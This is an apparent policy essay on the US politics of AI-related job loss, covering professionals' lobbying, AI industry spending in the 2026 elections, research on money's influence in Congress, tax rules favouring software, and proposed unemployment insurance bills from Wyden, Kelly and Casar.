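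Affluent people vote, volunteer and donate more than others. If Gilens and Page are right about affluent people's influence on policy, and fear of AI leads this group to support better unemployment insurance, such a policy should become more likely to pass. A general scheme would also cover clerks and factory workers, so it could bring together insecure and poor people in the kind of alliance that Rehm and colleagues describe.

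Changes in the parties could make the alliance easier. *Polarization of the Rich* documents a shift of affluent Americans towards the Democrats, so threatened professionals share a party with many low-income workers more often than before. Which party governs also matters. As Grossmann discusses in *Which groups win policy under each party?*, the groups that get the policies they want under Democrats differ from those that do under Republicans.

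But the statistics on influence come from a period when affluent people had little reason to fear automation. The influence attributed to affluent people may reflect support from employers and other powerful interests. If so, professionals could lose much of their influence when they ask for protection that their employers oppose. In Gilens and Page's results, a policy change had a 16% chance of being adopted when organised groups strongly opposed it, compared with 47% when they strongly favoured it.

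AI also divides the affluent. A developer and the executive who replaces that developer with AI may both be above the 90th percentile, and surveys average their answers together. Most of the measured harm so far has fallen on young people rather than established professionals. Some affluent parents may come to want protection because their children can't find work, but the surveys described earlier did not test this.

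#### The case that professionals protect only themselves

Professionals might instead seek rules that protect their own occupations. In the United States, state laws allow only licensed people to practise medicine or law, and the professions have often lobbied for such restrictions. They could seek similar rules against AI, such as a requirement that a licensed accountant review and sign everything an AI system produces.

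Such rules can be easier to win than general insurance because a small group gets the benefits while the costs are spread widely. Suppose a rule is worth $50,000 a year to each of 20,000 professionals, and 100 million customers pay for it. The professionals have a strong reason to campaign, but each customer loses only $10 a year and may never notice.

These rules are also worth more to a professional than unemployment insurance. American states cap weekly benefits, so a well-paid worker who loses a job gets only a small part of the old salary, while a rule that keeps the job preserves all of it. The OECD's survey fits this reasoning, since support for compensation fell as income rose but support for a robot tax did not.

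Copyright was prominent in the parliamentary speeches that Chueri and Törnberg studied, which also suggests that organised occupations can get politicians to discuss their particular problems.

Software developers would find licensing harder to obtain. Doctors can argue that patients need protection from incompetent treatment, but most software does not pose a comparable danger, and developers have no existing licence to defend. Even in a licensed profession, requiring a senior person's signature might not help new graduates, because an accounting firm, for example, could keep its senior accountants and use AI for the work that trainees used to do.

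The survey evidence slightly favours this narrower outcome, but it doesn't reliably show what professionals would do once many of them started losing jobs. In a better test, professionals whose jobs are threatened would choose between stronger unemployment insurance for everyone and a rule that protects only their own occupation.

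## Industry money in elections and lobbying

The protections that threatened workers ask legislators for would often impose costs on employers and AI companies, which can spend money to oppose them. The AI industry spent heavily on campaigns in the 2026 elections, but the money didn't all go to the same side, and it is hard to tell how much of it had the intended effect.

### When influence becomes capture

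A policy counts as captured only if it serves an organised interest against the wider public and would have been different without that interest's effort. People often say that an industry has captured a policy when they know only that the industry likes it.

Suppose a legislature rejects a bill that would require firms to give 90 days' notice before replacing staff with AI. Firms that were planning to replace staff benefit. If the rejection harms the public overall, and the bill would have passed without the firms' campaign against it, the firms have captured the policy. But if legislators would have rejected the bill anyway because they thought it would discourage hiring, they just agree with the firms.

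Firms can also change a law without harming the public. For example, a bill might define AI so broadly that it covers spreadsheets, and a lobbyist might persuade legislators to narrow the definition. This kind of lobbying is ordinary, and legislators would write worse laws without it.

People can usually see who gains from a policy, but it is much harder to know what would have happened without the lobbying. People may also disagree about what "against the wider public" means, since a policy can be popular with voters and still leave most of them worse off.

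### Why a few firms organise more easily than many workers

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat much larger ones. Everyone in a group benefits from a successful campaign, including those who didn't pay for it, so each member is tempted to let the others pay. This temptation is weaker when one member has enough at stake to pay for the whole campaign.

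Suppose a proposed restriction on AI would cost five firms $2 billion each. A campaign against it costs $50 million and raises the chance of defeating it by 10 percentage points. The campaign is worth $200 million to each firm on average (0.10 × $2 billion), so any one of them would gain by paying for all of it.

Suppose also that without the restriction, ten million workers each face a 2% chance of losing $50,000. Each worker's expected loss is $1,000, so together they have $10 billion at stake, the same as the firms. They could match the firms' campaign by giving $5 each. But if a $50 million campaign changes the odds by 10 percentage points, one worker's $5 changes them by about one in a hundred million. That change is worth a thousandth of a cent to the worker, so a worker who cares only about money will keep the $5.

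Uncertainty about who will lose their job also weakens the incentive to organise. If the 200,000 people who were going to lose their jobs knew who they were, each would have a good reason to organise, with $50,000 at stake. Graduates who never hear that a job they might have taken was cancelled don't have that reason.

Olson thought large groups mostly overcome the free-rider problem by giving members something others can't get, or by making everyone pay. Unions have done both. People also give money out of conviction, which the arithmetic above doesn't include. Workers also benefit when firms disagree with each other, as the AI companies did in 2026.

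### What the money is for

The most obvious use of money is to elect allies. This is expensive for what it achieves, since each new House member has only one of 435 votes.

Money can also deter opponents. If a group spends $8 million to defeat one critic, and twenty other politicians then decide to leave the subject alone, it has spent $400,000 per politician deterred. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that the AI groups' strategies were "partly about sending a signal to other politicians". The threat can work even if the critic wins, as long as other politicians don't want to face the same spending.

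A third use of industry money is lobbying over the details of a law, such as its definitions, exemptions and penalties. Lobbyists can do this after an election regardless of who won, and few voters will notice the result.

### Proposition 22

Proposition 22 in California is a good test of the definition of capture because the companies' role is clear. A state law that took effect in January 2020 made it much harder for companies to treat workers as independent contractors, who generally aren't entitled to the unemployment insurance, overtime pay and sick leave that employees get. In August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to treat their drivers as employees, and an appeals court upheld the order in October.

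By then the companies had put a measure on the November ballot to exempt themselves. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies spent about $205 million on it, roughly ten times as much as their opponents, mostly unions. It passed with 58.6% of the vote, after the companies had spent about $20 for each yes vote.

The measure guaranteed drivers 120% of the minimum wage, but only for the time between accepting a trip and completing it. Some drivers also qualified for help with the cost of health insurance. The legislature needs a seven-eighths majority to amend the measure.

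A trial judge struck the measure down in 2021, but an appeals court restored most of it in 2023 and the California Supreme Court upheld it in 2024. In 2025 the state gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise while remaining contractors, as part of a deal that also reduced the insurance the companies had to carry. Drivers have regained some bargaining power, but those who lose work to driverless taxis still generally can't claim ordinary unemployment insurance.

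Proposition 22 served the companies and would not have existed without them. The legislature and the courts had both sided against them. But it is much less clear that the outcome went against the wider public, because a majority voted for it. Passengers benefited from lower fares, and many drivers valued choosing their hours and feared losing that as employees.

Opponents of Proposition 22 argue that the campaign for it misled voters about how much drivers would earn. If better-informed voters would have rejected the measure, the industry captured policy through a popular vote. If most voters knew that drivers would give up employee status and preferred cheap rides anyway, the majority put its own interests above those of a minority, which is no better for the drivers.

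Spending this much doesn't guarantee a win. In 2022, online betting companies spent well over $150 million on a California measure to legalise their business, and about 82% of voters rejected it. But Native American tribes with their own casinos opposed that measure and had comparable sums to spend, whereas the unions that opposed Proposition 22 had only a tenth as much money as the companies backing it.

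### How the tax code treats workers and software

Tax rules can also influence how many workers AI displaces, though voters rarely think of them as labour policy. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the US taxes labour at 25.5% to 33.5%, depending on what is included. The rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

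The rates affect a firm's choice between paying a developer and buying software. If they are treated as shares of what the firm pays, a developer keeps $74.50 of each $100 at the 25.5% labour rate, while the people who supply and finance software keep $95.

Suppose the developer will do a task for $74.50 after tax, and the owners of a program that does the same task need $90 after tax. The developer would be $15.50 cheaper without taxes, but after adding them the firm has to pay $100 for the developer (74.50 ÷ 0.745) and only $94.74 for the software (90 ÷ 0.95), so it chooses the software. The firm saves about $5, while the economy uses $90 of resources on a task the developer would have done for $74.50.

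This matters only when the two costs are fairly close. If the software cost just $10, the firm would choose it under any plausible tax system. AI that does a task far more cheaply than a person would therefore displace workers even if the taxes were equal.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that moving to the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4%. This estimate depends partly on how much people cut their saving when governments tax capital. Economists who expect a large drop in saving usually prefer low taxes on investment, because more investment makes workers more productive and can raise their pay.

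#### The changes of 2025

The tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025 made investment even cheaper by permanently letting firms deduct the full cost of equipment and most purchased software in the year they buy it. Under the previous rules, the share they could deduct immediately would have fallen to 20% in 2026 and zero in 2027.

An early deduction is worth more than a late one. At a corporate tax rate of 21%, deducting a $100 purchase immediately saves a firm $21. If the firm instead had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, starting now, the savings would be worth about $18.40 at a 7% interest rate. So the change amounts to a discount of about $2.60.

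The law favours software over workers less than this suggests. Firms could already deduct wages immediately, so letting them do the same for equipment means company taxes now treat the two alike. Software's remaining advantage comes mainly from the payroll and income taxes on wages. The law also restored the immediate deduction for research done in the US, including software development, which firms had had to spread over five years since 2022. Much of this cost is developers' salaries, so this makes developers cheaper to employ.

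A firm that subscribes to an AI service can deduct the fee as an ordinary expense anyway. Companies that buy servers for data centres gain most directly, though competition may lead them to pass some of the savings on to customers.

The tax code is a weaker example of industry capture than Proposition 22. Firms that invest heavily benefit from these rules and lobby for them, but politicians of both parties have supported faster deductions since the early 2000s, often to stimulate a weak economy. Many legislators probably believe that investment is good for workers, so even if Acemoglu and colleagues are right that the rules cause too much automation, the legislators may have been sincerely mistaken.

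### AI money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry took its electoral strategy from cryptocurrency companies. Their super PAC, Fairshake, raised a very large sum for the 2024 elections, supported friendly candidates of both parties and attacked critics. In 2025, Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) attributes the law to this campaign. But the 2024 elections also put a president and a Congress friendly to cryptocurrency in office, so the law might have passed without Fairshake.

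#### Who paid, and for what

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, was also a spokesman for Fairshake. The network promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the US in AI. It mainly wanted a single national framework instead of separate state laws.

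The Public First network launched a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, has given $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic (2026) says the nonprofit can't use this money to influence any candidate's election. Restricted money may still help a campaign indirectly if it frees up money from other donors. The network's super PACs had their own donors, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

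A third set of groups attacked AI money itself. Guardrails Alliance drew support from employees of AI companies and from teachers' unions. It targeted candidates of both parties, according to Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, ran the advertisements against four House Republicans described earlier. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) calls these groups populists because they object more to who controls AI than to the technology.

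The table shows how each group did in the November general election.

| Group | What it wanted | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national law overriding state laws | Lost all three competitive races that Gage counts; most wins were in safe seats |
| Public First | Binding safety rules for the most advanced AI | All four Democrats named by Gage won; four of the five Republicans lost |
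| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | To make AI money a liability for candidates | All 11 targets lost, though both groups targeted the same Ohio senator |

By 6 November, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million. Leading the Future and its allies spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that wanted tighter regulation spent $44.4 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total of $79 million, from a different tracker. Either total is less than half of the $173 million spent on midterm advertisements about data centres.

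Olson's theory helps explain how a handful of people could fund a national campaign. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The theory explains less well why the other side spent more. This is partly because the industry was divided, and companies or employees that want binding safety rules can also have millions to spend.

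Leading the Future's donors did not stay united either. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after protests from OpenAI staff, and that an aide to Ron Conway, another major donor, said Conway regretted giving. The network reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 and ended the election with just over $20 million unspent.

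#### The New York primary

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had helped write the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. Leading the Future and its allies spent about $8 million against him, while groups that favour stronger safety rules spent about $19 million supporting him. Micah Lasher, another assembly member, won with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second.

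Leading the Future spent money against Bores, who lost the primary to Lasher, but this was at most a small victory for the group. Lasher was already expected to win. The retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had picked him as a successor, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million. Lasher also supported much the same AI regulation as Bores. In his victory speech, he said that he wouldn't take cues from either AI company on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment".

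The result also disappointed Public First, because Bores, its best-known champion, lost despite $19 million in support. We can't tell whether he would have done much worse without that support.

Before the vote, an observer in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) said that one junior member would have little effect on federal law, and that the main purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates. If that was the aim, the result in one district matters less than the effect on other politicians, some of whom don't seem to have been frightened. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PAC money and won a race for the state senate. Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

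These are only the politicians who spoke up. If a legislator was deterred from introducing a bill, people outside their office are unlikely to know. A better test would compare how many AI bills similar legislators introduced before and after the attack on Bores, separating those who faced a serious election challenge from those who did not.

#### Why win rates in safe seats mislead

As of July, before the general election, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. But some of the winners hardly needed help. In Texas, it spent $747,550 on the Republican Chris Gober and $511,025 on another candidate, Jessica Steinmann. Both won without a run-off, and Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* argues that their races were never close.

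Fairshake's 2026 record shows how much a group's win rate depends on which races it chooses. Its spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were likely or clear favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. If it had also backed candidates in another hundred safe seats, at a few thousand dollars each, its win rate would have risen to about 96% even if that money had changed no results.

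Giving money to a sure winner may still benefit the group, because the winner may be grateful or may want another donation in two years. But the win rate measures how well the group predicts elections rather than how much it influences them.

AI groups also had fewer chances to change results in November than their total spending suggests. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for and against Bores.

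#### Why the Democratic wave hides the effect of money

Leading the Future backed three candidates who lost competitive races: Darline Graham in the South Carolina Senate race, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. All three were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. A list of wins and losses also doesn't show whether advertising narrowed a defeat, for example from five points to three.

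The list is also less clear-cut than it looks. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that Leading the Future spent its $509,000 on Buckhout in the primary, which Buckhout won. The group also supported Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who won a seat that Gage lists separately from the safe ones. With so few races, counting one differently noticeably changes the record.

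The same problem affects the groups on the other side. Their targets lost 11 times out of 11, but this doesn't show that attacking AI money is a winning strategy. Nine of the ten people targeted were Republicans, and many Republicans lost without any AI group attacking them. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from California. A national swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat, but one race is too little evidence to base a strategy on.

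The Public First network backed candidates from both parties, so its results give a rough idea of how much the wave mattered. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. If the network's money or message had been decisive, the results should not have divided so neatly by party. The comparison is imperfect because the candidates ran in different districts and received different amounts.

Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and critic of cryptocurrency, lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024 after Fairshake spent heavily against him. Fairshake claimed credit for the defeat. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out, and he won. He faced different opponents in the two races, but the national mood had also changed, and it probably mattered more than the advertising in both years.

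To measure the money's effect, researchers would need to compare candidates who got it with similar candidates who didn't, looking at vote margins as well as who won. Even then, the comparison could still be biased, because groups choose candidates for reasons that also affect their chances of winning. Leading the Future preferred likely winners, which would make its money look more effective than it was. When groups spend heavily on races they fear losing, their money looks less effective than it was.

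#### How little of the money concerned jobs

The campaigns rarely asked voters to choose between AI policies, let alone policies on displaced workers. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement from Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA", while another in Texas promoted Gober as a "MAGA warrior". The version of the Texas advertisement that The Texas Tribune (2026) describes mentioned investment in technology to "defeat China" but didn't explicitly mention AI. AI and cryptocurrency groups ran a similar campaign in Illinois, and Fortune (2026) reports that they often lost there.

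When campaign advertisements do not mention AI, the election result does not show whether voters want it deregulated, and the winner has no mandate to deregulate it. The group paying for the advertisements may leave AI out deliberately. It only needs a friendly legislator to win, and AI is unpopular enough that mentioning it could hurt the candidate's chances.

The donors' policy demands also largely left out job loss. When Anthropic announced its second donation to Public First Action, it called for independent testing of advanced models, civil penalties, powers to block dangerous systems and tighter controls on chip exports, but did not mention unemployment insurance, retraining or layoffs. Even the network's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, was part of a campaign mainly about the risks of advanced AI. When Leading the Future talked about jobs, it accused its critics of preventing American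 workers from benefiting from the country's lead in AI.

Calling one side "pro-safety" can therefore mislead workers. A law that requires a company to test whether its model could help someone build a weapon does nothing for a developer who loses a job to that model. A legislator who won because of safety donors may also be willing to protect workers, but the donors haven't asked for that.

The fight still matters to workers indirectly, because a national law that overrides state AI laws could also remove state rules on layoffs or automated hiring, depending on how Congress words it. If Leading the Future can get a broad enough federal law, it doesn't have to oppose these state rules one by one.

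The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and their executives and investors to super PACs and related groups, and argues that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for". But these donors wanted different policies. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz both supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, and the Senate rejected it. Republicans have since tried several times to override state laws, without success.

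Congress has not passed a law on AI job loss. This suits companies that want to replace staff, and industry pressure may have contributed to it, but Congress fails to act on most subjects, and few voters have made this one a priority. The lack of a law therefore does not show that the industry has captured Congress. Showing that would require evidence that Congress would have acted without the pressure.

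### Whether money buys votes in Congress

Decades of research have found less evidence that campaign contributions buy votes than most people would expect. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to have the opposite of the expected effect. They also pointed out that companies give very little compared with what government decisions are worth to them. If such small contributions could buy votes, we would expect companies to give much more.

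It is hard to tell whether donations change votes, because donors give to people who already agree with them. Stratmann (2002), in *Can Special Interests Buy Congressional Votes?*, reduced this problem by comparing how the same House members voted in 1991 and 1998 on nearly the same question, whether to repeal limits on what banks could do. He estimated that an extra $10,000 from the banking industry made a member about 8 percentage points more likely to vote for repeal. But banks may also have given more to members they could see were already changing their minds.

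Another approach is to look at nearly tied elections, where chance largely decides who wins. *Quid Pro Quo?* (Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch, 2020) found no sign that companies gained in value when a candidate they had given to narrowly won. If donations bought valuable favours, investors should have pushed up those companies' share prices.

Campaign donations seem to buy access to members of Congress. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting about a bill. The group randomly described the attendees as either local constituents or local campaign donors. Offices offered a meeting with the member or the chief of staff about 12.5% of the time for donors and 2.4% for constituents. At those rates, a displaced worker who couldn't donate would apparently have had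 to ask about five times as many offices as a donor to get such a meeting. The experiment doesn't show that the meetings changed anyone's vote.

Research on lobbying is similarly mixed. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more resources was only slightly more likely to win. On most of the issues, nothing changed for years. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing only very slightly but was very profitable on average. Even a small effect can be profitable. If a rule is worth $10 billion to an industry, raising its chance of passing by half a percentage point is worth $50 million.

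Most of this research concerns direct contributions, which federal law limits to a few thousand dollars per candidate. A super PAC can spend millions on one race, and a legislator may fear that spending more than the loss of a small donation. Babenko and colleagues find that votes in Congress have become more responsive to the wealthy since 2010, which is a reason not to rely too much on the older results.

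The RAISE Act shows how an industry can come close to getting what it wants without defeating a bill. Before the law was final, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, persuaded legislators to reduce its penalties and weaken its reporting requirements. Leading the Future then supported the law, but still spent $8 million against Bores for having wanted a stronger one. The changes also brought the law closer to California's, and CNBC's account doesn't establish whether industry pressure led Hochul to ask for them.

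Small changes of this kind could decide whether a law on AI and jobs protects anyone. A bill might require notice whenever AI contributes to a layoff. If a lobbyist gets "contributes to" changed to "is the sole cause of", the legislature can still pass the bill and its sponsors can claim a victory, but an employer who also cites weak sales won't have to give notice.

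## What American legislatures have proposed, passed and blocked

Congress has not passed a notice requirement of this kind, or any other law written for people who lose work to AI. But its members have introduced many bills, and some states have gone further. These measures differ in whether they count job losses, prepare for them, or change something for workers now. If a developer were laid off, a reporting rule would count the lost job in government statistics, a plan to extend benefits in a slump would help only if the slump came, and a higher unemployment benefit would help with next month's rent.

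### Counting job losses

The first wave of bills in Congress mainly aimed to collect better data on how AI is affecting jobs and to support training through pilot schemes, grants and tax credits for employers. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, published by the research organisation GovAI in June 2026, reviews six such bills introduced between March 2025 and March 2026. GovAI calls them first steps and says a fuller response would probably include other measures, such as stronger unemployment insurance.

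Josh Hawley, the Republican critic of AI, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced one of the six, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in November 2025. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results, according to ESG Dive. The bill also covers positions that a company leaves unfilled because of AI, so the reports could in principle include jobs that graduates would otherwise have got.

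GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Suppose a company has 40 support staff, who each answer 25 enquiries a day. It installs software that can handle 40% of enquiries, and in the same month a drop in sales cuts daily enquiries from 1,000 to 750. The software handles 300 of those, and the remaining 450 need only 18 people, so the company lays off 22. It could honestly attribute 16 of the layoffs to the software, because the software would have eliminated that many jobs without the drop in sales. It could also honestly attribute only 12, because after the drop in sales it would have needed only 30 people even without the software.

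New York requires employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state to give 90 days' notice of large layoffs. Since March 2025, the state has also asked them on the notice form whether technological innovation or automation was a reason. None of the employers that had filed notices by early 2026, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had answered yes. Yet employers across the country publicly cited AI for about 55,000 of the job cuts they announced in 2025, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

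AI may have caused few large layoffs in New York, and some executives elsewhere may have mentioned it because investors like to hear that a company is using it. Alternatively, employers may have preferred not to disclose AI's role to a state government that might tax or regulate them. The answers on the form are consistent with both explanations. Firms that only stop hiring don't have to fill in the form.

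Other proposals would try to measure the technology itself. Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) describes plans for two prize competitions, one for tests of how well AI can automate or assist with particular tasks and one for accurate short-term forecasts of its effects on work. The forecasting prize would cost $6 million over five years. At a Senate hearing on the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, another of the six bills, witnesses mostly supported collecting more data. One witness, Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center, asked for common definitions of AI adoption so that researchers could "compare apples to apples", according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI’s Impact on US Workforce*. Common definitions would help because a firm with one chatbot subscription and a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI can both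 truthfully say they use AI.

### Bills that would pay for more help

The larger bills of 2026 would spend money on workers and mostly come from Democrats. By August, Democrats had about half a dozen competing approaches to AI, according to NOTUS's *Democrats' Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*. Three of them deal directly with job loss.

| Bill and main sponsor | Main help for workers | Source of money | Status in December 2026 |
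|---|---|---|---|
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act (Senator Ron Wyden) | Higher and longer unemployment benefits, income during retraining | A separate bill taxing data centres | Published in October, not enacted |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Senator Mark Kelly) | Higher unemployment benefits, paid service jobs, training | Three taxes on technology companies | Introduced in September, not enacted |
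| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Representative Greg Casar) | New jobs in housing, infrastructure and care | A tax on AI companies' sales | Introduced in August, not enacted |

#### Wyden's unemployment insurance bill

Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which handles taxes and unemployment insurance. The bill's co-sponsors are Michael Bennet, Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. News reports said it was introduced on 23 October, but the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) calls it draft legislation.

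States run unemployment insurance in the US, and some of them pay very little. Florida, for example, has long paid no more than $275 a week. Congress influences the states through employers' taxes. The federal unemployment tax is $420 a year for a typical worker, but employers get $378 of it back if their state's scheme meets federal conditions. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would add three minimum standards to these conditions:

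- Benefits must last at least 26 weeks.
- The weekly benefit must replace at least 75% of average pay in the claimant's best recent quarter, up to the state's maximum.
- That maximum must be at least two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage.

The third standard matters most for well-paid workers. Suppose the developer earned $2,500 a week in a state where the average is $1,500. Three-quarters of the developer's pay is $1,875, but the state could cap the benefit at $1,000, which is 40% of the old wage. A clerk who earned $1,200 would get $900, the full 75%. The bill would therefore be generous to most workers but much less generous to the professionals whom AI has newly put at risk.

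A proposed programme called Transition Wages would support workers displaced by AI while they retrain. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that they could get up to 26 additional weeks of support, but also cites a Roll Call report of income support lasting up to two years.

Wyden's second bill would end several tax breaks for data centres, including the immediate deductions described earlier. It would also put a new tax on data centre operators' gross receipts, meaning sales before costs, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. Because the two bills are separate, opponents of the tax could still vote for the benefits. But Congress could also pass the tax, which fits the public anger about data centres, and spend the money on something else.

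#### Kelly's fund

A bill from Kelly, an Arizona Democrat who may run for president in 2028, would tax digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI companies. The revenue would go into a fund, which would start with $30 billion from the Treasury and repay it over time, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). The fund would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of wages for 26 weeks. If the whole $30 billion went on benefits of $900 a week, it would cover about 1.3 million people for 26 weeks ($30 billion ÷ $23,400 each), but the bill would also pay for training, small businesses and other programmes.

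Kelly's office did not immediately say how much the taxes would raise. An excess-profits tax collects nothing from a company that is losing money, even if its software replaces many workers. A tax on digital advertising would bring in more reliable revenue, but it has little to do with which companies are displacing workers.

The bill could help the graduate as well as the developer, because it would pay people to do service work leading to careers that depend on human judgement and relationships. Gene Sperling, who has long argued for creating such jobs, said they could give experience to entry-level workers "being squeezed out by AI". Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) collects Sperling's endorsement and many others, including those of the Teamsters, the American Federation of Teachers and Gina Raimondo. But the bill had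 no Senate co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it. Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026, which would make large AI companies hand half their stock to a public fund, also had none.

#### Casar's jobs programme

Representative Casar, a Texas Democrat, has introduced a bill to fund jobs directly by taxing large AI companies. AI companies usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Each large company would pay tax on the value of the tokens it sells or on its revenue from AI products, whichever is higher, according to Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). The money would go to a Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, unions, charities and colleges to create jobs in areas including housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to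 fund jobs*, 2026).

Casar argues that the tax would also save existing jobs by offsetting the tax break that companies get when they automate. In the earlier example, the developer cost the firm $100 and the software $94.74, so a tax of about 6% on the software would make the developer the cheaper choice again.

AI companies are harder to tax when customers can download an open-weight model and run it without paying its maker. Casar's bill would therefore tax the company that uses such a model to reduce its workforce costs. The tax office would have to determine whether a company had used AI this way, much the same question employers answer on New York's form, and the company would owe less if it said no.

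#### The bipartisan draft and the work-search rule

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would mainly regulate AI companies, but it also includes rules for employers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in June 2026 as a discussion draft, a stage before a formal bill. According to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, the 269-page draft would affect how employers manage layoffs and treat workers who raise concerns about AI, and would increase federal monitoring of AI's effects on jobs. Such rules could give workers information and some protection against retaliation, but they would not replace lost income.

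Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Meanwhile, the Trump administration is trying to make existing benefits harder to claim through a rule that does not need a vote in Congress. In November 2026 the Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026) proposed that states require claimants to complete at least five work-search activities each week and report them before being paid. The department wants to make state rules more consistent and keep claimants in touch with employers. CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits* says that claimants would have to do more searching than they do now.

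### How an automatic trigger would work

Some proposed help would start only if the economy got worse. The law would set the trigger in advance, so workers would not have to wait for Congress to agree during a crisis. Casar's tax would rise with unemployment to pay for more jobs. Blake reports that under Wyden's bill, benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%.

Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) sets out the several steps in the 2025 version of Wyden's bill. The extra weeks of benefits came on top of the ordinary 26, so 8.5% unemployment would have meant 78 weeks in total, more than the 52 in news reports about the new bill. The new bill probably keeps lower steps of some kind, because the Senate Finance Committee says it builds on the old one and the section headings on triggers are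 almost the same.

The table's last column estimates how many more people than in November 2026 would have to be unemployed for the national unemployment rate to reach each step. In that month about 164 million people were in work and unemployment was 4.0%, so the labour force was about 171 million (164 ÷ 0.96).

| Average unemployment over three months | Extra weeks in the 2025 bill | Additional unemployed people needed |
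|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 13 | 2.6 million |
| 6.5% | 26 | 4.3 million |
| 7.5% | 39 | 6.0 million |
| 8.5% | 52 | 7.7 million |

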